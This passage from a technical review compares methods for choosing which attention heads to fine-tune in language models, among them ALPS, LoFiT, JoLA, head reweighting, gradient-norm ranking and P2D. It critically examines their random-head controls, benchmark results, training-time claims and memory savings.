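The control experiment is also puzzling. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, HiFi averaged 84.7, compared with 83.7 for training the three lowest-ranked heads in each layer and 82.4 for training three random heads. If the ranking reflected how useful heads are to train, random heads should fall between the highest and the lowest. They came last on every task, so chance is unlikely to explain this. Either the heads at both ends of the ranking are better than those in the middle, or the random run differed in some other way. HiFi's 2.3-point lead over random heads is therefore weak evidence for the ranking.

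### LoFiT: learn scales, then train offsets

*LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) uses training to identify which heads matter. Its method, localized fine-tuning (LoFiT), has two steps and keeps the model's original weights frozen in both.

The first step gives every head a scaling vector $a_h$, with one number for each component of the head's output $o_h$. The model multiplies the output by these numbers, component by component:

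$$o_h \;\rightarrow\; (1 + a_h) \odot o_h$$

The scaling vectors start close to zero, so the model initially behaves almost as it did without them. Training adjusts all of them together on at most 500 examples, with a penalty on their absolute values that tends to keep most of them small. A head's score is the length of its vector, $\lVert a_h \rVert$. LoFiT keeps the heads with the highest scores, usually 3% or 10% of all heads, and discards the scaling vectors.

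The second step trains an offset vector $v_h$ for each selected head on the same examples:

$$o_h \;\rightarrow\; o_h + v_h$$

The finished model is the original plus the offsets. Llama 2-7B has 1,024 heads with 128 output components each, so the first step trains 131,072 numbers. The second step trains 12,288 if LoFiT keeps 96 heads.

LoFiT edits the outputs of heads and leaves their weight matrices unchanged. Each head's offset is the same for every token and input. The output matrix turns it into a constant, $v_h W_O^h$, which the layer adds to each token vector regardless of which tokens the head attends to. Choosing a head for the second step therefore means choosing a layer and the 128-dimensional subspace in which that constant can lie. Training a head's query and key weights can also change which tokens it attends to, so the best heads for LoFiT may not be the best for a method like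 ALPS.

Yin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing heads, always training offsets afterwards. Random heads scored an average of 69.4 across three models and three datasets, compared with 71.9 for heads chosen by probes and 73.4 for heads chosen by scaling vectors. Training offsets for all heads and keeping the heads with the largest offsets scored only 69.9. Yin and colleagues suggest that scaling works better for selection because it can only strengthen or weaken what a head already outputs, and so is less likely to overfit a small dataset.

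In *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) object that LoFiT selects heads with one kind of edit and then trains another. Their method, JoLA, learns scales and offsets together, with a separate gate for each on every head. A penalty on open gates turns most edits off during training. With 200 training examples per task, JoLA averaged 70.6 on commonsense reasoning with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 66.6 for LoRA, 56.2 for LoFiT and 53.7 for the unmodified model.

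LoFiT scored 27.8 on a test of broad knowledge, compared with 40.0 for the unmodified model. Lai and colleagues averaged each method's results over five hyperparameter settings, which penalises methods that need careful tuning. The comparison also does not separate the effect of choosing better heads from the effect of using two kinds of edit.

### One number per head

Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, reduced the adjustment to a single number per head, $\beta_h$. The attention block then adds this sum to the token vectors:

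$$\sum_h (1+\beta_h)\, O^h W_O^h$$

Setting $\beta_h$ to 0 leaves the head unchanged, 1 doubles its contribution, and −1 removes it. Training starts with every $\beta_h$ at zero, keeps all other weights frozen, and minimises the usual supervised loss plus a penalty on the size of the $\beta$ values. Afterwards, multiplying each head's slice of the output matrix by $1+\beta_h$ builds the change into the model, which runs no slower than before. Each query head has its own slice even when heads share keys and values, so reweighting one head doesn't change what the other heads in its group compute.

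Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads, so the method trains 512 numbers, compared with 106,496 for the smallest version of LoRA. Oikarinen and colleagues designed the method for text classification with very few labelled examples, including detecting phishing links and prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Each training prompt contains ten labelled examples, and the loss covers the answers to all ten. This format improved every method by about ten points, so Oikarinen and colleagues used it for the baselines too.

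| Labelled examples | Reweighting | LoRA | AdaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.95 | 68.27 | 71.22 |
| 30 | 79.83 | 77.32 | 77.47 |
| 100 | 82.68 | 83.05 | 82.70 |

The table gives average accuracy over four models and six datasets. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. With about 300 examples or more, other methods did better than reweighting. This is expected, because a single number can strengthen or weaken a head but cannot change what it computes.

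Reweighting normally adjusts every head. Penalizing the absolute values of $\beta$ makes it a selection method by pushing many of those values to zero. On the phishing task with 100 examples, changing one of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B raised accuracy by about two points, and changing five raised it by about four.

Two heads in layer 15 received large positive weights on all four datasets that Oikarinen and colleagues examined. Removing both heads lowered average accuracy from 70.7% to 66.8%, and doubling both raised it to 71.7%. A head in layer 14 received a large positive weight only on the phishing task, where the only example label it attended to was "Phishing".

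### Ranking heads by gradient norm

A gradient can be used to score heads without training anything first. Shi and colleagues let the base model answer the training prompts, score the answers, and compute the gradient of the reinforcement-learning loss without updating any weights. Each head's score is the norm (the length) of the part of the gradient that belongs to its weights. For a set of heads $S$, the squared norms add up:

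$$G(S)^2 = \sum_{h\in S} \lVert \nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L} \rVert^2$$

The theory behind the score uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If training changes only the heads in $S$, their weights move directly against the gradient:

$$\frac{d\theta_S}{dt} = -\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}$$

By the chain rule, the loss changes at a rate equal to the gradient times the speed of the weights:

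$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dt} = \nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}\cdot\frac{d\theta_S}{dt} = -\lVert\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}\rVert^2 = -G(S)^2$$

Of all sets of $k$ heads, the $k$ heads with the largest gradient norms therefore give the fastest initial fall in the loss. Suppose a model has four heads with gradient norms 3, 2, 1 and 1. Training all four lowers the loss at an initial rate of 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 15, the sum of the squared norms. Training only the top two gives a rate of 13, or 87% of the total, and training only the bottom two gives a rate of 2, or 13%.

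The head that lowers the loss fastest at the start of training may not lower it the most overall. Suppose the loss has a slope of 3 along one head's gradient direction and a curvature of 9, so that it levels off quickly. Training that head can lower the loss by $3^2/(2\times 9) = 0.5$. Training another head, with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 0.5, lowers the loss more slowly at first but can lower it by 1 in total.

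*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) applies the same reasoning to models that process images and text. It estimates the change in loss from updating a head's value matrix as minus the squared gradient norm. It then picks heads in each layer that differ from one another, rather than simply those with the highest scores.

Shi and colleagues appear to rank whole groups of heads that share keys and values. Their plots count "attention-head groups", and the percentages they report for Qwen3-4B are consistent with selecting 144 of the model's 288 groups. Training whole groups avoids the problem ALPS has with shared keys and values.

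### Beyond the first step

The derivation applies only to the moment training starts. To extend it, Shi and colleagues assume that the gradient norm changes smoothly. Let $g$ be the gradient for the trained heads and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The assumption is that, throughout training,

$$\frac{|g^\top H g|}{\lVert g\rVert^2} \le c$$

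for some constant $c$. The squared gradient norm can then grow or shrink by a factor of at most $e^{2ct}$ by time $t$. If $\bar G$ is the root-mean-square gradient norm up to that time, the total fall in the loss is $t\,\bar G^2$, and

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-e^{-2ct}}{2ct}}\;G(S) \;\le\; \bar G \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{e^{2ct}-1}{2ct}}\;G(S)$$

Time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so 600 steps at 0.000003 give $t = 0.0018$. With $c = 100$, the average norm stays between 0.92 and 1.10 times its initial value, and the initial ranking should remain a good guide.

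Shi and colleagues state that the two factors are between 0.5 and 3 in most cases. Even then, the theorem guarantees that one set of heads stays ahead of another only if its initial norm is more than six times as large. In the example with four heads, the top pair's norm is only about 2.5 times the bottom pair's. The measured values of $c$ are also sometimes much higher, reaching 5,450 when Qwen3-4B was learning to follow instructions. With that value, the bound allows the average norm over 600 steps to be anywhere from 0.23 to about 4,100 times its initial value.

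When the ranking was recomputed after 200 to 600 training steps, between 72% and 95% of the units initially in the top half were still there, compared with 50% expected by chance. But *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), a method for deleting heads, recalculates its gradient-based scores at every deletion step because old scores can become misleading. These findings are compatible because deleting a head changes the network abruptly, while fine-tuning with a small learning rate changes it gradually.

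### The connection to Adam

Gradient flow is also a poor description of Adam, the optimiser Shi and colleagues used, because Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight. They therefore give a second argument. Adam's usual step $\Delta$ minimises the first two terms of this expression:

$$m^\top\Delta + \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\Delta^\top D\,\Delta + \lambda\sum_h\lVert\Delta_h\rVert$$

Here $m$ is Adam's running average of past gradients, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $D$ contains the factors Adam uses to rescale each weight. The third term, a group-lasso penalty, penalizes the size of each head's update. It makes the update exactly zero for every head with $\lVert m_h\rVert \le \lambda$. If four heads have averaged gradients with norms 3, 2, 1 and 1, setting $\lambda = 1.5$ means that only the first two train. Raising $\lambda$ removes heads in order, starting with the smallest norm.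 The gradient norm at the start of training serves as an estimate of $\lVert m_h\rVert$.

This ranking depends on how the penalty measures the size of an update. If the penalty used Adam's scale, $\lVert D_h^{1/2}\Delta_h\rVert$, the ranking would instead use $m_h^\top D_h^{-1} m_h$. The difference can matter. For example, a head with one gradient entry of 3 and eight zeros has the same gradient norm as a head with nine entries of 1. If the optimiser moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same small amount, the loss falls three times as fast for the second head.

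In practice, the two rankings gave similar results. Shi and colleagues calculated how much of Adam's predicted improvement is lost by updating only the half of the heads with the largest $\lVert m_h\rVert$. The lost improvement was 1% to 16% greater than with the best possible half.

### What each score needs and measures

| Score | Task data for scoring | Backward passes for scoring | What a high score indicates |
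|---|---|---|---|
| PAD score (ALPS) | None, but needs a task-tuned model | None, apart from training the task-tuned model | Fine-tuning changed the head's weights a lot |
| Probe accuracy | Correct and incorrect answers | None | The head's output distinguishes correct from incorrect answers |
| HiFi | Inputs without labels | None | The head's output is varied and correlated with that of other heads |
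| Scaling vector (LoFiT) | Example answers | A training run | Rescaling the head's output helps with the task |
| Single weight (reweighting) | Labelled examples | A training run | Strengthening or weakening the whole head helps |
| Gradient norm | Prompts with rewards, or example answers | One for each batch scored | Small changes to the head's weights would lower the loss quickly |

Probe accuracy and the HiFi score describe what a head outputs. The gradient norm and the scores learned by LoFiT and reweighting describe how the loss responds to changing the head, which is closer to what training does.

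### Informative heads may not be the best to train

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether probes find special heads. They repeated the truthfulness experiment on Alpaca-7B, a model based on LLaMA-7B, with the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. With the original fixed shifts, editing these heads worked clearly better than editing random ones. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the edits on pairs of true and false answers, editing random heads often worked just as well as editing the probe-selected heads, and both worked about as well as an edit trained on the attention output matrices of the whole model.

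They then trained edits at 24 randomly chosen single heads. At five of these heads, the edit worked as well as editing the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The original advantage of the probe-selected heads may therefore have come from how the shifts were calculated. The probe and the shift use the same recorded outputs, so a head that separates true from false answers poorly also gives a noisy shift.

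The edit adds a vector only through the chosen heads, but its strength depends on the outputs of all heads in the layer. This helps the random heads, because their edits can use information from more informative heads in the same layer.

This result seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that probe-selected heads beat random ones even with trained offsets. Differences in how the studies measured performance may explain part of the conflict. Wang and Veitch found that probe-selected heads had no advantage when the model wrote its own answers, but a small one on multiple-choice questions, which Yin and colleagues used for TruthfulQA in their comparison. A probe learns to separate a fixed set of true and false answers, so it makes sense that it finds heads that help a model choose between such answers.

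Probe accuracy can also be high in almost every head. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that selects heads in a robot-control model by classifying their activations. Even the 20 worst heads together reached 81.25% accuracy, which suggests that most heads carried some information about the task. When most heads carry such information, finding it in a particular head is a weak reason to train that head.

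A successful edit also does not show that the best place was chosen, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out. The most direct check is to train each candidate separately and compare the results with the score. Shi and colleagues made this comparison for layers, using other researchers' earlier results from training one layer at a time on mathematics. For five layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, the gradient norms gave the same order as the training results, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two orders disagreed on three of the ten pairs of layers. The gradient norm therefore contains some information about which layers are worth training, but a ranking of layers cannot show which heads to choose within them.

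## Training experiments: selected heads against random heads, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Three sets of experiments compare training selected heads with training the same number of random heads. Chen and colleagues ran two with supervised fine-tuning, first for ALPS and later for P2D, and Shi and colleagues ran the third with reinforcement learning. Selected heads usually did better, by an average of one or two points for ALPS and almost ten for P2D. In reinforcement learning, their results ranged from 2.5 points worse than random heads to 15 points better.

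### ALPS on three Llama models

For ALPS, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on 200,000 general conversations, 262,000 mathematics problems and 110,000 coding examples. Each run lasted three epochs. They tested each fine-tuned model on the subject it was trained on, using two benchmarks for general ability, two for mathematics and four for coding. The table gives the average over all eight benchmarks.

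| Attention weights trained | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (full fine-tuning) | 26.54 | 38.97 | 51.16 |
| None | 26.95 | 38.27 | 49.82 |
| Random 10% of heads | 27.25 | 39.73 | 50.44 |
| Random 10%, spread evenly over layers | 27.20 | 39.76 | 50.48 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 28.22 | 40.12 | 51.18 |
| 10% with the highest PAD scores | 29.29 | 40.70 | 52.41 |

ALPS beat full fine-tuning by 2.75, 1.73 and 1.25 points, random heads by 2.0, 1.0 and 2.0 points, and LoRA by 1.1, 0.6 and 1.2 points.

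Chen and colleagues mention no repeated runs, but the two random selections of heads roughly show how much chance affects the scores. On single benchmarks, they typically differ by about a point in either direction. Differences of that size would move the eight-benchmark average by 0.3 to 0.5 points, or somewhat more because the coding benchmarks overlap. The selected heads' lead over random heads is well above this range on the 1B and 8B models, so it is probably real, but on the 3B model it could be chance.

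Part of ALPS's gain comes from GPQA, on which the smaller models did no better than guessing. The test consists of four-choice science questions, so random answers score 25%. On the 1B model, full fine-tuning scored 18.75 and ALPS scored 26.16, which accounts for a third of ALPS's 2.75-point gain over full fine-tuning. On the 3B model, GPQA accounts for about half of ALPS's lead over random heads, although ALPS scored only 24.33 on it.

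Coding makes up half of the average. On the 8B model, training no heads gave a higher coding average (63.1) than training random heads (60.4) or full fine-tuning (62.3), and ALPS was only slightly higher (63.6). Most of ALPS's lead over random heads on this model therefore comes from coding, where training random heads lowered the score and training selected heads barely changed it.

Full fine-tuning also looks like a weak baseline. On the 1B model it scored 17.82 on GSM8K, while training with every head frozen scored 23.35. Chen and colleagues give a single learning rate, 0.00002, and do not describe tuning it for each method. Full fine-tuning might have done better with a lower rate or fewer passes through the data, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. The results therefore do not show that ALPS would beat either baseline at its best settings.

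### P2D on seven- and eight-billion-parameter models

The P2D experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, DialogSum and BioInstruct. Chen and colleagues trained on 90% of each dataset and tested on the rest. They averaged every result over three random seeds but do not report how much results varied between seeds. P2D normally selects training examples as well as heads, so the runs on the full datasets are the fairest test of head selection.

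| Weights trained, full dataset | GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-7B | Average, three models and three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.31 | 31.93 |
| Random 10% of heads | 68.12 | 46.64 |
| LoFiT | 79.23 | 53.31 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 80.14 | 54.25 |
| All | 81.55 | 54.70 |
| 10% with the highest PAD scores | 83.03 | 56.22 |

Selected heads beat full fine-tuning in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. They beat random heads by 9.6 points on average, and by 14.9 points on GSM8K with Qwen-2.5-7B. These gaps are far larger than those for ALPS.

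The 8.3-point improvement that Chen and colleagues highlight comes from comparing the complete P2D method, which uses a tenth of the heads and a tenth of the data, with training all weights on a tenth of the data chosen by an earlier method called Nuggets. P2D scored 51.87 and the Nuggets baseline 43.54. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data scored 54.70, 2.8 points higher than P2D. On the small datasets chosen by Nuggets or by IFD, another earlier method, training all weights did slightly better than training only the selected heads.

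Chen and colleagues also tested LoRA at four ranks, training Qwen-2.5-7B on a tenth of the data. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 improved the GSM8K score from 71.83 to 75.18, and raising it to 256 added only 0.24. Rank was therefore not what limited LoRA's performance, but they did not try different learning rates.

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the full datasets. Training only the selected heads gave better results than both full fine-tuning and LoRA at every size and on every task.

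| Gain over full fine-tuning | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| DialogSum | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| BioInstruct | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

They conclude that the gain grows with model size, but in their table the 32B gains are smaller than the 14B gains on all three tasks. They also state that P2D with a tenth of the data beats full fine-tuning on all three tasks at 14B and 32B. This is true at 32B, but at 14B P2D scored 37.84 on BioInstruct and full fine-tuning on all the data scored 43.12. They did not train random heads in any model above 8B, so it is not clear how much the choice of heads matters in larger models.

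### Reinforcement learning with half of the heads

Shi and colleagues ranked heads by gradient norm and trained the top half, the bottom half or a random half, with all other weights frozen. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics, instruction following and basic coding for 400 to 600 steps. The first number in each cell is accuracy on problems similar to the training data, and the second is accuracy on a different benchmark for the same skill.

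| Model and task | Original | Top half | Bottom half | Random half | All attention | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 26.6 / 70.2 | 36.7 / 76.7 | 30.9 / 73.6 | 38.6 / 79.2 | 36.0 / 76.7 | 35.3 / 73.6 |
| 1.7B, instructions | 41.7 / 17.7 | 57.3 / 22.2 | 47.0 / 15.9 | 51.6 / 19.7 | 60.2 / 22.9 | 54.6 / 19.7 |
| 1.7B, coding | 53.7 / 33.6 | 59.5 / 35.2 | 57.8 / 33.9 | 58.5 / 35.6 | 53.9 / 33.3 | 61.6 / 34.4 |
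| 4B, mathematics | 42.4 / 81.4 | 56.9 / 86.6 | 50.8 / 84.1 | 53.3 / 83.6 | 53.5 / 85.1 | 58.2 / 88.2 |
| 4B, instructions | 50.5 / 21.0 | 60.7 / 25.6 | 52.5 / 25.4 | 56.3 / 25.3 | 63.9 / 27.7 | 59.2 / 24.0 |
| 4B, coding | 64.6 / 46.3 | 69.8 / 53.0 | 67.1 / 47.0 | 66.7 / 37.9 | 68.8 / 50.8 | 66.4 / 43.6 |

The top half beat the bottom half in all 12 comparisons. This is good evidence that gradient norm separates better heads from worse ones. A larger learning rate for the bottom half narrowed the gap in some cases but generally did not close it.

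The top half of heads scored higher than the random half in nine comparisons and lower in three, all on the smaller model. These results are hard to interpret because the random half has only one reported run per task, while the results for the top half, the bottom half and all attention are averages over three seeds. Scores can vary widely between seeds. With all attention weights trained, the standard deviation was 10.9 points for the 1.7B model on coding and 8.6 for the 4B model on mathematics. The top half's largest lead, 15 points on the second coding benchmark, is partly due to the random run scoring well below the original model.

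Training the top half of the heads scored higher than training all weights in nine of the 12 comparisons. Training all attention weights did better on instruction following for both models and usually a little worse elsewhere. The coding scores need some caution because the first coding test uses the same problems as the training set, with stricter checks on the answers.

The random control also differs from the top half in how its heads are distributed across layers. Shi and colleagues drew the random heads separately within each layer, so half of the heads in every layer were trained. They chose the top half from the whole model, so those heads could be concentrated in certain layers. A further experiment, on instruction following, takes the top half of the heads within each layer, which helps separate the effect of which heads are chosen from the effect of how they are distributed.

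| Heads trained, accuracy on following instructions | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Random half of each layer | 51.6 | 56.3 |
| Top half of each layer | 52.6 | 57.8 |
| Top half of the whole model | 57.3 | 60.7 |

Choosing better heads within each layer added only 1.0 and 1.5 points. Also using the ranking to choose more heads from some layers than from others added another 4.7 and 2.9 points. On this task, most of the advantage over random heads seems to come from choosing layers.

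Shi and colleagues also trained a third model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to follow instructions, and the pattern was the opposite. Training the top half of heads in the whole model reached 69.9%, while training the top half in each layer reached 84.6%. The bottom half in the whole model reached 53.5%, and the bottom half in each layer reached 61.5%. Spreading the training over all layers therefore helped with both the top and bottom halves. There was no random run for Mistral, so a random half of each layer might have beaten the top half of the whole model.

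Single-layer experiments also suggest that the choice of layer matters. Shi and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on one layer can match training all parameters. Of the five layers compared in Qwen3-4B-Base, layers 16, 14 and 11, near the middle of the network, gave the best results. Ranking these five layers by gradient norm gave the correct order. The same method was less accurate for Qwen3-8B-Base, where it ranked layer 0 third out of five although training that layer gave the worst result.

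### Training more or fewer heads

ALPS and P2D both train 10% of the heads by default. Chen and colleagues tested other percentages for ALPS and later for P2D, where they also increased the number of random heads. The P2D columns are averages over three models and three tasks on the full datasets.

| Share of heads trained | ALPS, 1B | ALPS, 3B | ALPS, 8B | P2D, selected | P2D, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
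| 0% | 26.95 | 38.27 | 49.82 | 31.93 | 31.93 |
| 10% | 29.29 | 40.70 | 52.41 | 56.22 | 46.64 |
| 30% | 29.00 | 39.99 | 51.62 | 55.70 | 47.44 |
| 50% | 27.12 | 38.42 | 50.96 | 55.84 | 48.74 |
| 70% | 26.59 | 38.23 | 50.59 | 55.97 | 48.17 |
| All weights | 26.54 | 38.97 | 51.16 | 54.70 | 54.70 |

For ALPS, selecting 10% of the heads worked best on every model, and most of the benefit disappeared by 50%. For P2D, the share of selected heads hardly mattered on the full datasets. Neither set of experiments tried a share between 0 and 10%, so the best share could be below 10%.

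In reinforcement learning, by contrast, Shi and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose as they trained more heads (the top 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%), although a small share already gave most of the improvement. Training extra heads may do more harm in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate a fixed set of answers and can overfit them. That would explain the decline for ALPS, but not the nearly flat P2D scores.

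### Which other weights did ALPS train?

The experiments probably disagree about random heads partly because they trained different weights outside the heads. When Chen and colleagues froze every attention head in the ALPS experiments, the 8B model still learned. It solved 70.7% of the problems in the HumanEval coding benchmark after training on code, 32.4% after training on mathematics and 33.3% after training on general conversations. A completely frozen model would have scored the same in all three cases.

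The ALPS mask covers only query, key and value weights, so the learning must have happened elsewhere, most likely in the MLP layers. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues do not say whether they trained those layers, and their released code includes the program that selects heads but not the one that trains them.

If everything outside the mask was trainable, the descriptions of the experiments are misleading. The query, key and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B hold about 0.8 billion of its 8.0 billion weights, so freezing nine tenths of the heads would leave about 91% of the model trainable. The comparison of ALPS with full fine-tuning would then set training 91% of the weights against training all of them. The LoRA comparison would be uneven too, since LoRA at rank 128 trains about 75 million added weights and freezes all the original ones.

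Chen and colleagues state explicitly that P2D freezes the MLP layers. They put its trainable share at 0.94% of Qwen-2.5-7B.

This difference would affect the random control. In the 8B ALPS experiment, training no heads already gave 49.82, so the best choice of heads could add only 2.6 points. With P2D, training no heads leaves the original model, which averages 31.93. All 24 points of improvement have to come from the trained heads, so a bad choice can lower the score much more.

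The results in *S²FT* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) fit this explanation. The researchers first trained randomly chosen individual weights of Llama-3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems. With 10% of the weights, the model learned the training data about as well as with full fine-tuning. On harder mathematics and on commonsense questions, it did better than full fine-tuning, which did better than LoRA. Their own method trains a few heads and a few MLP channels in each layer. These can be chosen in four ways based on the size of weights, activations or gradients, but by default they are chosen at random. This default version beat LoRA by an average of 4.6% on commonsense reasoning and 1.3% on arithmetic. Random selection can therefore work well when some MLP weights are also trained, though these results do not show how much the heads contributed.

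### Why the P2D control is still puzzling

Frozen MLP layers do not explain all of the P2D results. Shi and colleagues froze them too, and on Qwen3-1.7B, training a random half of the heads gave 90% of the average improvement from training the top half. On Qwen3-4B, the random half gave only 36%, largely because of the bad coding run.

P2D's random heads look better by the same measure. With 10% of heads trained on the full datasets, random heads gave about 70% of the improvement that selected heads gave on both DialogSum and BioInstruct, but only a third on GSM8K. Much of the gain on the first two tasks may come from learning the expected style and length of an answer, which many different sets of heads could support.

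The hardest result to explain is that training more random heads hardly helped. A random 70% of the heads in Qwen-2.5-7B would include, on average, about 55 of the 79 that P2D selects. Because heads share keys and values, training that many would also update nearly every key and value matrix. Yet the model scored 69.87 on GSM8K with the random 70% trained, compared with 83.03 with the selected 10%.

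Training many extra heads cannot explain this gap, because the selected 70% scored 81.98. It is also unlikely that the random sets left out indispensable heads, because either the sets for all three seeds would have to lack the same few heads, or many different heads would have to be individually essential. LoRA changes all the heads, through low-rank updates to the same three kinds of matrix, and scored 80.14. It would be surprising if training most of those weights directly scored ten points worse.

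The random runs may therefore have differed from the selected runs in more than the choice of heads. Training all attention weights with the MLP layers frozen would help to test this. If that run scored about 82, the choice of heads would be unlikely to explain the low result at 70%. Chen and colleagues don't report such a run, and their full fine-tuning baseline also trains the MLP layers.

A better control would use several random sets of heads, give each set the same number of trainable weights as the selected heads, distributed the same way over layers, and keep the MLP layers frozen in every run. None of the three experiments does all of this. The evidence favours selected heads over random ones, but the ten-point advantage in the P2D results is not a reliable estimate of how much selection helps.

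### Training time

The speed-ups reported for ALPS are large. The table also shows the total time including the full fine-tuning run that first produces the task-tuned model, as in the main experiments.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | ALPS training | Speed-up | Both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.02 hours | 0.40 hours | 5.1 times | 2.42 hours |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.40 hours | 1.05 hours | 4.2 times | 5.45 hours |
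| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.67 hours | 2.18 hours | 3.5 times | 9.85 hours |

Counting that first run, ALPS takes 20 to 28% longer than full fine-tuning, unless developers get the task-tuned model in less time or reuse the selected heads on other datasets.

The speed-ups are also larger than expected from the computation that freezing weights saves. Running the model forwards and passing gradients back through its layers take about two thirds of the computation in a training step, and freezing avoids neither. Computing the gradient for each weight takes the rest. Freezing nearly all the weights therefore saves about a third of the computation and makes the step at most 1.5 times as fast. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing research by Thinking Machines Lab, similarly reports that LoRA uses about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning.

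Freezing weights can also save time because the optimiser has fewer numbers to update and processors that train a model together have less data to exchange. Chen and colleagues calculate that, for Qwen-2.5-7B on several processors, P2D reduces this exchange from 30.4 to 0.3 gigabytes per processor at each step. Training with P2D on the full dataset took 62% as long as full fine-tuning on four A100 processors and 54% as long on eight.

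They estimate separately that training a tenth of the heads in Qwen-2.5-7B is 1.72 times as fast as full fine-tuning. This is more plausible than the ALPS figures, although both sets of experiments used eight A100 processors. If ALPS trained the MLP layers, it should have been hardly any faster than full fine-tuning, because it would still have computed gradients for most of the weights. The timings therefore suggest that those layers were frozen, but the scores with all heads frozen suggest that they were trained, so the timed and scored runs may have used different settings.

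In P2D's timings, full fine-tuning takes 1.00 units of time on all the data and 0.45 on a tenth of it, which implies a large fixed overhead. If the rest of the time is proportional to the amount of data, it accounts for 0.61 units of the full run. Training selected heads takes 0.54 and 0.17 units, so its proportional part is 0.41. The time per example thus falls by a third, as the arithmetic predicts. The rest of the time saved comes from a smaller fixed overhead, which matters less in longer runs, so the speed-up on a large dataset should be closer to 1.5 than to 1.72.

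These timings seem to include the time spent finding the heads. Training random heads took 0.49 units on the full data and 0.12 on a tenth of it, each 0.05 less than training selected heads, and a fixed selection time would explain this constant difference. Selection therefore takes little time in P2D, but training random heads or using LoRA (0.60 units) is also fast.

The sevenfold speed-up in the P2D abstract is relative to Nuggets, which takes longer just to choose data than full fine-tuning takes in total. The complete P2D method is about three times as fast as ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, and much of that speed-up comes from using less data.

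The savings also depend on how the program freezes heads. Setting unwanted gradients to zero after computing them, as the ALPS formula describes, saves no computation on those gradients. Yang and colleagues instead reorder the weight matrices so that the selected heads sit next to one another. The program can then treat them as one smaller matrix, compute gradients for that matrix alone, and store only the part of the input it needs. The researchers report training steps 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as full fine-tuning, using as little as a third of the memory. Compared with LoRA, speed and memory use each improved by about 10%.

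### Memory

Shi and colleagues report the memory needed for gradients at four bytes per weight.

| Model | All weights | All attention | Half of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4 GiB | 1.3 GiB | 0.66 GiB |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.0 GiB | 3.5 GiB | 1.8 GiB |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 GiB | 5.0 GiB | 2.5 GiB |

Most of the memory saving comes from freezing everything outside attention. For Mistral-7B, this saves 22 GiB, and freezing half of the heads saves another 2.5 GiB. Shi and colleagues do not report a speed-up, and they note that their code does not yet take full advantage of the frozen heads.

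## Reusing heads chosen on one dataset to train on another

In its main form, ALPS takes longer than ordinary fine-tuning because it requires a fully fine-tuned model to choose the heads. Reusing those heads could make up for the extra time. Chen and colleagues tested reuse on another dataset for the same task, and Yin and colleagues, using LoFiT, tested reuse on different tasks. Reuse in a later version of the model appears to be untested.

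### The ALPS transfer test

Chen and colleagues used ALPS to choose heads with UltraChat (general conversations), MathInstruct (mathematics) and MagiCoder (coding). They then trained those heads on three smaller datasets for the same tasks: 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, 50,000 problems from Camel-math and 20,000 examples from CodeAlpaca. The table gives the average of the general, mathematics and coding scores.

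| Attention weights trained | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (full fine-tuning) | 14.14 | 25.12 | 32.77 |
| None | 16.03 | 23.84 | 30.06 |
| Random 10% of heads | 16.45 | 27.18 | 33.77 |
| Random 10%, spread evenly over layers | 17.27 | 26.97 | 32.69 |
| LoRA | 18.49 | 27.52 | 33.72 |
| 10% chosen by ALPS on the earlier dataset | 19.68 | 27.86 | 34.67 |

Training only the reused heads beat full fine-tuning by 5.54 points on the 1B model, 2.74 on the 3B model and 1.90 on the 8B model. Training only random heads also beat it, by 2.31, 2.06 and 1.00 points. The selection therefore accounts for the remaining 3.23, 0.68 and 0.90 points, or 58%, 25% and 47% of the gain.

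The lead over random heads also varies a lot between tasks.

| Lead of reused heads over random heads | General | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
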